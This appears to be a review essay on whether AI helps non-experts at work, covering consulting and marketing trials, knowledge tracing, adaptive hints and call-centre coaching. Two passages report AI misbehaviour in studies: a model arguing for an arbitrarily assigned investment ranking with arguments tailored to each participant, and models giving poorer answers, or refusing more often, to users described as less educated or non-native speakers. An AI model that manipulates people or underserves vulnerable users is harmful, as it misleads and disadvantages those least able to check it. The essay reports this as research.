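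Vendraminelli and colleagues explain the pattern by "knowledge distance", or how far a person's own occupation is from the one whose work they are doing. They call the point where AI stops closing the gap a "GenAI wall". Interviews after the experiment suggested how distance might make AI less helpful. According to Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, marketers and web analysts both understood what an article is for, such as holding a customer's attention and getting them to act. Marketers had never written such articles but could tell a good draft from a bad one.

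The technologists treated the article like technical documentation. They cut "marketing spin", shortened the text below the length that search engines favour, and removed the lines inviting readers to take the next step. One data scientist said he preferred "articles that are clear and direct". Another "added random stuff" to make the text sound more like marketing.

On this account, the technologists made the AI's draft worse. But Harvard Business Review also reports that many of them copied and pasted the AI's suggestions. Iavor Bojinov, one of the study's researchers, told the workplace publication Charter that people in a field they don't understand "are just performing at the baseline of the model". Both could have happened, but they lead to different conclusions. If the technologists' articles were about as good as the unedited drafts, then the marketers improved on the AI by about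 half a point. If the technologists' edits lowered the quality, the marketers may have done well mainly by leaving good drafts alone, and IG could have helped the technologists by telling them not to edit. A score for the unedited draft would settle this, but none of the published accounts gives one.

Non-experts can also struggle because they have the wrong habits, not because they lack knowledge. A consultant who has never coded has few opinions about Python and may accept a sensible suggestion, while a developer has strong opinions about clear writing, most of them good ones for a technical manual. Wrong habits fit the IG interviews at least as well as distance between fields does. If habits are the problem, workers would have trouble in any field that looks familiar to them but follows different rules, however near or far it is from their own.

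The three groups at IG also differed in ways other than distance. Researchers can't randomly assign people to be developers or marketers, and the two groups may differ in how much they write, how they regard marketing, or how hard they try at a task they will never do again. With only three groups and one kind of article, the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of distance.

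### What explains the different results

In both the BCG and IG trials, AI brought outsiders closest to experts on tasks with a clear structure and helped less on open-ended ones. At IG, the structured task was the outline and the open-ended one was the article. At BCG, consultants closed 78% of the gap with experts on coding, where the instructions spelled out how to handle the data, but 40% on prediction, where they had to choose their own method. Scoring may contribute to this difference, since full marks are easier to earn when there is a list of steps to follow. But the pattern also holds at IG, where the executives rated both tasks on the same five-point scale.

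Distance from the field limited the gains from AI mainly on the open-ended tasks. On the outline at IG, technologists did about as well as marketers, and on coding and statistics at BCG, the people furthest from the field gained most. On the BCG prediction task and the IG article, outsiders with relevant knowledge benefited from AI, while those without it hardly did. The difference on the prediction task (27 points against 9) was not statistically significant, so the agreement between the two trials is only suggestive. In the German trial, apprentices gained most on the task they had trained for, which is consistent with this pattern, but the three tasks also differed in ways other than their distance from the curriculum.

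People's own accounts seem to contradict this. In *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026), researchers reported that AI helped them most in the fields they knew least. A specialist in operations management learned little from it about her own field, but said it was "also educating me" in labour economics, her second field. Another participant used it to find concepts in a new field and then searched for them. These reports are about discovering ideas, and nobody graded the resulting research. Someone can learn most from AI in an unfamiliar field and still do their worst work there. Academics entering a second discipline also already have research training, so they may be closer to IG's marketers than to its technologists.

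A worker's ability to check the output may matter more than how far the task is from their own field. The detailed BCG results support this. On the coding task, ChatGPT closed about 90% of the gap between consultants and data scientists in combining and filtering the data, where wrong code often stops with an error message or returns an empty table. It closed about 69% of the gap in handling missing values and duplicates, leaving consultants 20 points behind, compared with 6 to 8 points on the other stages. Code that ignores a duplicate record runs without error and gives a plausible wrong answer, so the consultant has to think to check for duplicates.

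The statistics task shows a similar pattern. Consultants with ChatGPT were only 3 points behind the data scientists at finding errors in a written analysis plan, but 19 points behind on questions about plots. The instructions told them not to paste questions or images into ChatGPT, so they had to describe each plot in words. The remaining gap may therefore come partly from the difficulty of describing a problem to a chatbot, which patients also had with their symptoms. None of the trials deliberately varied how easy the work was to check, so checkability is only a plausible explanation.

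Time limits probably made the AI look more useful at BCG and in Germany. Consultants without ChatGPT spent an average of 78 of their 90 minutes on the coding task and fell furthest behind in its last stage, combining and filtering, as they would if they were running out of time. Given a week, many of them could have learned enough Python to do better. The German apprentices had even less time, at 20 minutes per task. At IG, by contrast, people without AI took about four times as long over their articles, and the technologists among them matched the quality of those with AI. Under a tight deadline, working faster can also improve quality, but a manager with a flexible deadline may see only the gain in speed.

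Newer models may also make a difference, but these trials can't show their effect. The BCG consultants used GPT-4 in early 2024, and IG ran its experiment in the same year. The German apprentices had GPT-5 in late 2025, yet their gains on the harder tasks fall between those of the BCG consultants on statistics and on coding. Because the tasks, time limits and scoring all differed, that comparison gives almost no evidence about the models. Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to move as AI improves, and advise companies to keep checking where it is. They also advise training people in the basics of a field rather than only in using AI, because the IG technologists were good with AI tools and still wrote weaker articles. The German and Texan results suggest that skill with AI matters too, at least when people already know something about the subject.

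### Does the non-expert still add anything?

By late 2026, AI agents can finish many data and coding tasks like those in the BCG trial without help. Consultants had to do part of the work in that trial because its designers had picked tasks that GPT-4 got wrong. If an agent now gets the coding task right by itself, a consultant who passes on its answer closes the whole gap without adding anything to the quality of the work.

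Even for GPT-4, the trial doesn't show how much the consultants added to what the model could do alone. The BCG Henderson Institute describes AI as an exoskeleton that lets people do more than either they or the AI could alone. Wiles and colleagues say that GPT-4's own answers would have been incorrect, but nearly all of the consultants' final answers on the coding task were incorrect too. The consultants got credit for each correct step, so GPT-4's unaided attempt would have to be scored the same way to show whether they improved on it.

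Whether a reviewer helps depends on how good the AI already is. Suppose an agent's work is right with probability p. A person reviewing it fixes a wrong result with probability f and spoils a right one with probability s. The chance that the final result is right is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)f

which is higher than p only if p is below f / (f + s). Take a non-expert who fixes 20% of wrong results and spoils 5% of right ones. The break-even point is 80%. If the agent is right 60% of the time, this person raises the figure to 65%. If it is right 90% of the time, the same person, with the same skill and care, lowers it to 87.5%.

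This makes the IG technologists' editing look more harmful as models improve. A non-expert who changes only what is plainly wrong has an s close to zero and does little harm, but probably doesn't help much either. Bojinov told Charter that outsiders may catch "blatant" errors but in general can't improve the AI's work. In *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026), one system administrator estimated that AI can complete 60% to 70% of a task, and that the remaining adjustments take expertise. If that is right, non-experts are least able to do the work that AI leaves to people.

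Non-experts can still contribute facts the agent has no way of knowing. A marketer who asks for an analysis of two campaigns may know that the website failed during one of them, which the agent could not learn from the sales figures alone. But the non-expert often also has to see why a fact matters, which takes some knowledge of the field. Ma and colleagues gave professionals a staff dataset and a brief saying that it had no record of who had left, and most of the resulting models were still meaningless.

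The marketers had shown that they could do the writers' job with AI, but IG kept its expert writers as editors after the experiment. Olga Pirog, IG's former head of data and AI, told Harvard Business Review that the AI went on to write first drafts, which left the writers free to refine them.

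## How instructions are fitted to the worker

The technologists and marketers at IG used the same AI tools but needed different help from them. A marketer who could already tell a good draft from a bad one might have wanted several drafts to choose from, while a developer might have needed a warning not to cut the closing invitation to readers. An assistant that tailors its instructions tries to detect such differences and act on them, in a loop:

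1. Estimate something about the worker, such as how much they know or whether they are stuck.
2. Choose a form of help.
3. Observe the result.
4. Update the estimate.

The assistant can vary the amount of detail, the order of the material, the timing, the vocabulary and the use of pictures. It can give the answer or just a hint.

### Estimating what the worker knows

The simplest way to estimate someone's knowledge is to ask them. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) had 40 university students research topics in chemistry, computer science and business with a chatbot. Before each question, the students rated their own expertise on five levels from novice to expert. On a quiz marked out of nine, students who called themselves novices in a subject averaged between 5.1 and 5.8, and those who called themselves proficient or expert averaged above 7. But students changed their ratings during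 a session, raising them as a topic became familiar and lowering them when they met something unexpected.

Asking workers for their level of expertise before every question would soon annoy them, so Park and colleagues tried to infer it from the question and how the person typed it. For each word, their software records how long the person held the keys, the gaps between key presses, the number of deletions and the typing speed. It passes these measurements to GPT-4.1 with the text of the question and ten of the person's earlier questions, each with the person's self-rating. The typing can settle the level when the wording is ambiguous. One student asked the chatbot for everything about two ways of scheduling a computer's tasks, which looked like a beginner's question, but typed the technical terms quickly and without corrections. The software correctly predicted a self-rating of expert.

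The predictions differed from the self-ratings by 0.40 levels on average, compared with 1.16 for the best earlier method. The earlier method is a weak baseline, because about half the questions came from self-described novices and a program that always answered "novice" would have been off by about 0.95 levels. With the wording and the ten earlier questions but no typing data, the error was 0.49, so adding typing data reduced it by only about a fifth. Predictions were worse when the ten examples came from other people, as they would on a worker's first day, when the worker has no earlier questions to use. Park and colleagues also warn that typing is affected by tiredness, unfamiliar keyboards and motor impairments.

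### Knowledge tracing

Self-ratings show what people believe about their own knowledge, while past performance shows what they can do. The classic way of using it is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed in the 1990s for software that taught programming. It treats each skill as either known or unknown and keeps a running probability, P, that the person knows it. Besides a starting value for P, it needs three numbers:

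- slip (s): the chance that someone who knows the skill gets a step wrong
- guess (g): the chance that someone who doesn't know it gets a step right
- learning (t): the chance that someone who doesn't know it picks it up during a step

After a correct step, Bayes' rule gives

P(known | correct) = P(1 − s) / [P(1 − s) + (1 − P)g]

and after a wrong one

P(known | wrong) = Ps / [Ps + (1 − P)(1 − g)]

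The software then allows for learning during the step:

new P = P(known | result) + [1 − P(known | result)] × t

Suppose P starts at 0.30, with a slip chance of 0.10, a guess chance of 0.20 and a learning chance of 0.10. After one correct step, P rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 0.66, and allowing for learning raises it to 0.69. A second correct step raises it to 0.92. If the first step had been wrong, P would have fallen to 0.05, and allowing for learning would have raised it to 0.15.

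Guidance makes this calculation less useful, because someone who follows good instructions can get a step right without knowing the skill. If the instruction raises the guess chance to 0.80, a correct step moves P only from 0.30 to 0.33, before any allowance for learning. An assistant that ignored this would classify the users who follow its instructions most closely as experts and give them less help.

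Chen, Zhang and Ma (2026), in *PACE*, describe software that estimates how well a trainee has mastered each skill and gives less credit for prompted successes. They built it with the emergency call centre in Nashville, where new call-takers practise on simulated calls. For each of 1,053 skills and conditions, such as checking whether a patient is conscious, the software keeps one total of evidence that the trainee has mastered it and another of evidence against. The estimate is the first total divided by the sum of both. If the caller prompted the right action, the success adds only 0.5 to the evidence in favour. A misconception adds 1.5 to the evidence against, and a slip adds 0.5. If both totals are 2, the estimate is 0.50, which falls to 0.36 after a misconception or 0.44 after a slip.

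No trainee could be tested on a thousand skills one by one, so the software also uses each result to update its estimates for similar skills. It multiplies the estimate for the observed skill by a similarity score, then averages the product with the old estimate for the related skill. As published, this rule can lower a trainee's estimate on one skill even when they did well on a similar one. If the estimate is 0.90 on the observed skill and 0.80 on the related one, and the similarity is 0.8, the related estimate falls to 0.76.

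Standard knowledge tracing also assumes that people never forget a skill they have learned. Chen and colleagues instead lower each estimate as time passes since the trainee last practised, quickly at first and then more slowly, at a rate fitted to that trainee.

### More detail for beginners

Once the assistant has estimated the worker's level, the simplest way to choose help is to follow a fixed rule. In ExPerT, this rule is part of the chatbot's instructions, which describe each level. Novices get simple, concrete explanations, beginners get step-by-step guidance, and experts get dense answers with technical terms.

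The case for such a rule comes from the expertise reversal effect, in which detail that helps novices hinders experienced people. Slava Kalyuga, John Sweller and their colleagues named the effect in 2003. In their earlier experiments with electrical trainees, beginners learned more from circuit diagrams with explanations built in, but after more training they did better with the diagram alone. The usual explanation is that working memory is limited. A beginner needs the text to make sense of the diagram, while an experienced person spends effort reading it and matching it to what they already know. The assembly workers at Fraunhofer Italia similarly wanted full guidance mostly for relearning the task, not for daily use. In the ultrasound trial by Lenning and colleagues, however, the AI's suggestions helped the experienced doctors and not the novices. Beginners may need some basic skill before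 detailed instructions help them.

Tailoring the amount of detail improves results only if some workers do better with more detail and others with less. Suppose that with a short instruction, beginners do a job correctly 40% of the time and experienced workers 80%. If a detailed instruction raised both figures, it would be best to give it to everyone. But suppose it raises beginners to 70% and lowers experienced workers to 75%. With equal numbers of each, giving everyone the detailed instruction results in an average of 72.5%, while giving it only to beginners results in 75%.

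Imperfect tailoring can do worse than no tailoring. In this example, a beginner who wrongly gets the short version loses 30 points, while an experienced worker who wrongly gets the detailed version loses 5. If the assistant misjudges more than one in seven of each group, the results are worse than if everyone got the detailed version. When too little help does much more harm than too much, a sensible design is to show the detail by default and let workers hide it.

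Park and colleagues showed 40 students two answers to each question, one tailored to their self-rated level and one not, without telling them which was which. The students rated the tailored answers 4.36 out of 5 on average and the others 3.71. In a follow-up, 16 of the students rated new answers to their old questions. Answers with no tailoring scored 3.59, answers tailored to the self-rating 4.01, and answers tailored to the software's prediction of their level 3.98, so predicting someone's level worked about as well as asking for it. For questions on which people had called themselves intermediate, tailoring to the self-rating made no difference (3.67 against 3.66), perhaps because a chatbot's ordinary answers already suit someone in the middle.

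These ratings don't show whether the students worked any better. Everyone saw both kinds of answer, so the quiz scores can't show which kind taught them more.

### Stepping in when the worker is stuck

An assistant can also tailor the timing of its help, since people often don't ask for help when they need it. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) cite research in which fewer than 10% of people filling in online surveys used the optional explanations of questions. They built a system that looks for signs that a person is stuck and offers help without being asked.

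The 32 participants answered general-knowledge questions with five possible answers. Electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance, which rises when a person is aroused or under strain. The software also counted how often the mouse cursor reversed its vertical direction and how long it hovered in one place. It estimated mental load separately from skin conductance and from cursor movement, and used the higher estimate. If that estimate exceeded the person's threshold, a pop-up offered help. A person who accepted could select any part of the question, and a language model explained it.

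The threshold began at 12 and moved after every question. A lower threshold means that the software offers help more readily.

| What happened | Answer right | Answer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help offered | +1 | −4 |
| Help offered and accepted | −1 | −2 |
| Help offered and declined | +4 | +2 |

Each person answered 20 questions under these rules, 20 with the rules reversed, and 20 with random changes to the threshold. They got 62% right under the intended rules, 55% with random changes and 51% with the rules reversed. Liu and colleagues emphasise the rise from 41% to 62%, but the 41% comes from a calibration block that everyone did before the adaptive help began. That comparison mixes the effect of good timing with the effects of practice and of having any help at all.

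Even the seven-point lead over random changes may come from the amount of help people received rather than its timing. People accepted an average of 9.8 explanations in 20 questions under the intended rules, compared with 6.8 under random changes. Seven points is 1.4 more correct answers out of 20, so the three extra explanations would account for the whole lead if about half of them turned a wrong answer into a right one. To isolate timing, a trial would have to give people the same amount of help at different moments.

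The rules also require immediate feedback on whether each answer was right. This is easy to give in a quiz, but in most work, people discover mistakes, such as an error in a spreadsheet, much later or not at all.

### Letting the software find out which help works

Liu and colleagues wrote their rules in advance. A learned policy instead uses past results to choose which help to give each worker, usually with a method called a contextual bandit. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler has to divide their money between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. "Contextual" means that the choice can depend on the person and the case.

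Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built a tool called Modiste that starts with no information about a new worker. For each case, it does the following:

1. For every form of help, predict how likely this worker is to get the case wrong with that help. One version uses the worker's average error on the most similar past cases. Every prediction starts at 0.5.
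2. Subtract a bonus from each prediction, larger for help that the tool has tried less.
3. Give the help with the lowest result.
4. Let the worker decide, then check the answer.
5. Add the outcome to the record and use it for the next prediction.

Suppose that on similar cases a worker has been wrong 20% of the time over many tries with the AI's answer, and 50% of the time over two tries without it. Subtracting bonuses of 0.05 and 0.40 from these error rates gives 0.15 and 0.10. The tool picks the lower result, so it leaves the worker unaided this time. It predicts fewer errors with the AI's answer, but two tries are too few to rule out that the worker is good at these cases.

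Learning a policy requires this trying-out, or exploration. Some workers get help that is probably worse, to test whether it is. In a learning app, this leads to a few wrong answers, but when a nurse is scanning a patient, a worse picture could affect the patient's treatment. The method also assumes that a worker's skill doesn't change. If someone has improved since last month, the average still includes last month's errors, so they may keep getting help they no longer need.

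Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste with 80 people recruited online. In one task, 30 of them identified animals in blurred pictures with either no help, a model's prediction, or labels chosen by several other people. The researchers corrupted the inputs so that the model was reliable for some animals and the human labels were reliable for others. By the last ten pictures, people using the better version of Modiste made fewer errors than those given any fixed form of help or those whose help was chosen by a policy learned from ten earlier participants. However, only five people used each version, and the researchers had designed the task so that the best help would vary.

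The other task was closer to real work. Fifty people answered questions on computer science, biology, mathematics and US foreign policy, with or without an early language model's answer. People using Modiste did better than those working unaided, but no better than people who always saw the model's answer. Most participants did better with the model on almost everything, so tailoring could add little. Modiste did learn to hide the model's answers in mathematics, the model's weakest subject, from some people who were good at mathematics.

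### One best hint for everyone

The largest test of tailored help comes from online science courses run by CK-12, a US non-profit. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) compared kinds of help that students got between a wrong answer and their next try at the question. The software first chose the help at random. The results for one biology question, about proteins in cell membranes, show how much the choice can matter.

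| Help after a wrong answer | Students | Right on the second try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 872 | 31.3% |
| Hint explaining the prefix "mono-" | 986 | 69.3% |
| Hint explaining the word "integral" | 940 | 25.5% |
| Explanatory paragraph | 940 | 77.4% |
| Definitions of two related terms | 936 | 25.9% |

Experts wrote all of this help, but two of the four kinds did worse than no help. Exploration also meant that some students got less effective help than others. By the table's figures, about 490 more of the 940 students who got the "integral" hint would have been right the second time if they had seen the paragraph instead.

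The software then learned the best help for each question and gave it to everyone. A live trial randomly assigned more than 166,000 practice sessions to use either the learned choices or random ones. In biology, the learned choices raised the share of correct second tries from 58.5% to 68.3%, and the share of sessions in which students reached their practice target from 67.6% to 71.2%. Both measures improved in all six courses.

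Schmucker and colleagues next tested whether choosing help for each student would work even better. They had data on students' ability, response times and past use of the site, among other things. For each of 7,548 kinds of help, they compared a personalised policy with one that gave everyone the best help for that question. Personalising significantly improved second tries for 3 of them and students' estimated ability for 1.

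Students responded differently to some of the help, but personalising is worthwhile only when the best choice of help differs between students, as it does in an expertise reversal. If a paragraph raises strong students' scores by 5 points and weak students' by 30, both groups should get it. In these courses, the best choice almost never differed between students.

The result may not carry over to all guidance. Most of the questions tested recall, and Schmucker and colleagues suggest that students might differ more on questions that require deeper understanding. A few hundred students for each kind of help is also too few to detect small differences. Still, it looks better to start by improving the one instruction everyone gets for a step than by fitting it to each worker. This needs no information about the worker, and the burden of trying out bad versions is shared among all users.

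### Choosing the goal

The help a learned policy gives depends on the measure of success it is trained on. For the biology question above, students who got the paragraph were most often right on their second try, but those who got the "mono-" hint had slightly higher estimated ability at the end of the session. That difference was within the margin of error. Across the 178 biology questions where the kind of help clearly affected final ability, students got 67.2% of second tries right under a policy trained only on second tries, and finished with an ability score of 0.25. Under a policy trained on ability, they got 60.6% right and finished with a score of 0.33. An employer faces the same choice between getting the current job done and having a worker who needs less help later.

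Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, treat accuracy and learning as separate goals. Their software chooses between no help, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, and help on request. It bases the choice on the kind of question, the AI's uncertainty, and the person's competence and knowledge of the concept involved. It uses reinforcement learning, which can account for a whole sequence of choices, whereas a bandit algorithm accounts only for the next result. This matters because withholding an answer can seem like a mistake on the current question but help several questions later.

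Chen and colleagues chose a riskier measure of success for their call-taker training software. After observing a trainee for 15 sessions, the software starts to pick practice calls, five at a time, from 297 scenarios. Like Modiste, it sometimes tries options that don't look best. It measures success by the rise in its own estimates of the trainee's skills, so it could come to favour calls that raise those estimates over calls that teach the most.

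The evaluation doesn't rule this out. In the main test, language models played the trainees, at skill levels the researchers set. These simulated trainees became competent 19.5% faster than with the best competing methods and finished with 11% higher mastery. Training officers also agreed with 95% of the software's judgements on real cases, so its choices are probably reasonable. Neither result shows that human trainees handle emergency calls better with the software.

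### Tailored arguments about investments

Tailoring can also make advice more persuasive without making it better. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 Americans with investing experience ranked three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discussed their rankings with GPT-5.4, and then ranked the companies again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in rotation, regardless of its merits. The researchers had picked companies for which any order was defensible, so moving towards the AI's ranking was not an improvement.

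The researchers varied two kinds of tailoring independently. In one, the AI matched its style to the participant's personality, for example by using more exclamation marks with extraverts. In the other, it tied its arguments to the participant's job, age, income, household and values. The evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same. The researchers also used other AI models to compare the transcripts and found that the conversations covered the same information.

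| | Not tailored | Tailored to circumstances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking (maximum 4) | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Judged the AI's advice right (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |

Matching the AI's style had no reliable effect on any of the decision measures. Tailoring to circumstances changed decisions, but not people's ratings of the AI's intelligence, trustworthiness, likeability or response quality. A company that monitored its assistant only by user ratings would have missed the change. User ratings were also a poor guide in the trial by Tan and colleagues.

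Less expert investors seemed easier to persuade. Those who called themselves beginners or intermediate moved 1.40 towards the AI's ranking on average, compared with 0.96 for advanced and expert investors, and 52.0% of them changed their ranking, compared with 38.6%. Rahman and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and neither difference remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Three other differences did remain significant. Less expert people felt more influenced, and their confidence in their ranking rose by 8.8 points out of 100, against 4.0 for the more expert. The more expert people rated the AI as more ethical and sincere (5.46 out of 7, against 4.75). There was no reliable sign that tailoring affected less expert people more than experts, so the less expert were apparently more open to the AI's arguments in general.

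The workers who could gain most from tailored instructions are also the least able to tell when those instructions are wrong. The experiment used a question with no right answer, so it can't show how often tailoring would lead beginners into mistakes.

### Poorer answers for some users

A chatbot may also adjust its answers to the user without being asked. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short description of an imaginary user before science and general-knowledge questions. They varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin but kept the questions the same. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 all answered less accurately when the user was described as less educated or as a non-native speaker of English, and the drop was largest for users who were both. Claude 3 Opus also refused to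 answer nearly 11% of questions from users described as less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when no user was described.

In this case the estimate about the user changed the facts in the answer, when it should have changed only the wording. The people affected are often those who could gain most from AI guidance, such as workers with little schooling or migrants doing a new job in a second language. Real users seldom provide a biography, but their spelling and phrasing give similar clues, and an assistant with access to past conversations has many more.

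All three models are now several generations old, so results from 2024 can't show whether current ones do the same. An employer could check its own assistant with little effort by sending it the same questions with different descriptions of the user and grading the answers. Deliberate tailoring needs the same check. ExPerT tells the chatbot to avoid unnecessary complexity for novices, but a simpler answer could leave out a warning that novices especially need. Park and colleagues asked the students whether they were satisfied with the answers but did not grade whether the simplified ones were still correct and complete.

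## Tailored advice and coaching in the workplace

Call centres are a good place to test tailored advice, because they already record what workers say and how each conversation ends. Software can turn these records into advice in a few steps:

1. Record the worker's calls or chats, with outcomes such as how long each one took and whether it solved the problem.
2. Compare them with a standard, such as the conversations of the most successful colleagues.
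3. Give the worker advice on their own case, either as a suggested reply during the conversation or as feedback afterwards.

The standard can also come from managers, who define good and bad habits in advance, or from experts who have explained their reasoning aloud.

Live suggestions are mostly tailored to the customer's problem rather than to the worker. A new recruit and a veteran with the same customer would probably see much the same suggested reply. Feedback after a conversation can be tailored more closely to the worker because it draws on their past conversations.

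Unlike the nurses with ultrasound probes, most people in these studies were doing the job they had been hired for, though many were new to it.

### Suggested replies in technical support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answer technical questions by text chat for a large business-software company. The AI assistant in the study used GPT-3, which the assistant's developers had trained further on past chats labelled with their outcomes, giving more weight to chats by top performers. Top performers tend to ask more questions before they propose a solution, which takes time at first but avoids solving the wrong problem. Habits like this are hard to put in a manual, but a model can learn them from examples.

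During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the worker could send, edit or ignore. When the assistant had too little training data on a topic, it suggested nothing.

The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. The researchers compared the change in each worker's results after getting it with the change over the same months among workers who didn't have it yet. Managers chose who went first, which makes this weaker evidence than a randomised trial. But the gain did not shrink when the researchers based the comparison on when each team first got the assistant rather than on which workers the managers had picked.

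Workers with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour, up by 0.30 from an average of 1.97. Customer satisfaction and the share of chats that ended in a solution barely changed on average. The least skilled fifth of workers solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Workers who had the assistant from their first day solved 2.5 problems per hour after two months, a rate that others took eight to ten months to reach.

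With the AI assistant, the most skilled fifth of workers solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems and got slightly lower satisfaction scores. Both declines were statistically significant. These workers have little to learn from an assistant trained on top performers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that its suggestions may have distracted them, or tempted them to send a ready-made reply when they would have written a better one.

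The time saved also depended on how common the problem was. Chats about payroll and accounts, which made up half of all chats, became about 10% shorter. Chats about moderately rare problems became 14% shorter, and those about the rarest became 11% shorter. Workers already know the common problems well, and the assistant has seen few examples of the rarest.

### How the conversation changes at Alibaba

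Alibaba ran a randomised trial of a similar assistant on its shopping platform Taobao in early 2024. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 5,940 customer-service workers, all with less than a year in the job. About half got an assistant that read the chat and suggested what the problem was and how to solve it. Everyone could search a library of standard replies.

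Over four weeks, access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the customer's problem by 7.9%. The chats overall were only 1.1% shorter, about five seconds out of nearly eight minutes. Customers' ratings rose by 0.042 on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within three days, 38% on average, did not change.

These averages include many chats in which workers ignored the suggestions. In the data on ratings, access raised the share of chats in which workers used a suggestion by about 23 percentage points. If the assistant affects ratings only when workers use it, the effect of using it is 0.042 / 0.228, or about 0.18 points.

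Ni and colleagues' more novel conclusion is that workers who used the assistant took a more active role in the conversation. The assistant helped mainly at the start of a chat, but these workers also replied 7.7% faster at the end, when the customer confirms that the matter is settled. They sent more messages for each customer message, without spending more time typing. Customers wrote shorter messages, uploaded fewer pictures and more often replied with just a brief confirmation.

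This could help customers, who often struggle to describe a problem, as users of medical chatbots do. But customers also gave the worker less detail. The rate of repeat contacts did not change, which suggests that the missing detail did no harm on average, and also that the more active conversations didn't solve more problems. The assistant did not change Alibaba's limits on what workers may offer a customer.

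The gains again went to the weakest workers. Access raised ratings by an estimated 0.81 points among the fifth of workers rated lowest before the trial. It lowered ratings by 0.28 points among the top fifth, whose customers were slightly more likely to come back with the same problem.

Luck may explain part of this pattern. Ni and colleagues ranked workers on four weeks of ratings, only about 33 per worker, so some workers fell into the bottom fifth because of an unlucky month and would have recovered without any help. Yet the estimated gain of 0.81 is as large as the whole rise in the assisted workers' own ratings, from 2.18 to 2.98. If that estimate is right, equally low-rated workers without the assistant did not recover at all, which would be surprising. The true effects at both ends of the ranking may therefore be smaller.

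Ni and colleagues have separate evidence on why the top fifth did worse with the assistant. Workers at Alibaba handle two or three chats at once. The researchers estimate that using the assistant in every chat, rather than in none, increased the time these top-rated workers spent away from a given chat by 27% and slowed their replies by 9%. It also raised the share of customers who came back within ten minutes by 3.5 percentage points. The researchers think these workers paid more attention to their other chats and left customers waiting. The 27% figure is only weakly significant, but divided attention fits the evidence better than blind trust in the AI, since the top fifth used suggestions in 18% of chats and the bottom fifth in 39%.

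### Too much feedback for the weakest

A coach can also review conversations after they end and tell the worker what to improve. Luo, Qin and colleagues (2020) gave an early warning about automating this kind of coaching in *Coaching Sales Agents?*, which reports three randomised experiments with two financial-technology companies. The AI coach analysed sales agents' conversations with customers and gave the agents feedback.

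In one experiment, 429 agents received coaching from either an AI or a human. Middle-ranked agents gained the most from the AI coach relative to the human one, while bottom-ranked and top-ranked agents gained little extra. Bottom-ranked agents suffered most from information overload because the AI gave them more feedback than they could absorb. Top-ranked agents were the most averse to taking advice from an AI.

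The researchers then limited how much feedback the AI gave and tested this version on 100 other bottom-ranked agents, who improved substantially. In the remaining experiment, with 451 bottom-ranked and top-ranked agents, human managers passed on the AI's feedback. Both groups did better this way than with the AI or a human coach alone, and the bottom-ranked agents gained more.

A beginner may need a full explanation of one mistake and still be unable to work on ten at once. The overload may therefore be consistent with the expertise reversal effect, in which beginners benefit from more detail. A coach for beginners could explain each mistake more fully but correct fewer at a time.

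Casenave and Schmitt (2025), in *Comparing AI coaching and sales manager coaching*, report that concrete, detailed coaching from a manager increased salespeople's confidence in their abilities. When the coaching came from an AI, concrete, detailed advice was less effective than more general advice.

Workers' distrust of AI can also lower their performance. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which a financial-services company randomly gave 265 employees feedback from an AI or a manager. The company separately randomised which source employees were told the feedback came from, so some got AI feedback under a manager's name and others the reverse. The AI's feedback led to 12.9% higher performance than the managers' feedback, but employees who believed their feedback came from an AI performed 5.4% worse than those who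 believed it came from a manager. If the two effects simply multiply, honestly labelled AI feedback would still be about 7% better than honestly labelled manager feedback (1.129 × 0.946 = 1.07).

Tong and colleagues found that the AI pointed out more mistakes than managers did and made more recommendations for each one. This helped on average, but similar feedback overloaded the weakest sales agents. The penalty for the AI label was smaller among longer-serving employees, and the researchers suggest that companies use AI feedback for veterans and human managers for novices.

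### Trainers who can see every call

A large European financial company avoided both problems by giving the AI's analysis to trainers instead of workers. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, followed 147 people in its call centre, who answered about 188,000 calls in 2023. Most of them already had a one-to-one session with a trainer about every two weeks. Before each session, the trainer used to pick three calls to review.

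The average worker took nearly 200 calls a month, so the trainer learned very little from three calls. If a worker handles one call in 20 badly because of a gap in their knowledge, the chance that three random calls include at least one of the bad ones is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

The new software transcribes every call and labels its topic, its pauses and the worker's habits of speech, using categories the company chose. Trainers see the results and decide what to pass on to workers, who have no direct access. The sessions otherwise continue as before.

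Calls had lasted just over ten minutes and became about 60 seconds, or 9% to 10%, shorter. Newer workers improved by 17% and longer-serving ones by 7%. Newer workers put customers on hold for less time and got better at topics they had found difficult. Longer-serving workers spent less time talking because they used fewer filler words such as "um" and fewer uncertain phrases such as "I think". Customer satisfaction rose slightly, but this was only marginally significant.

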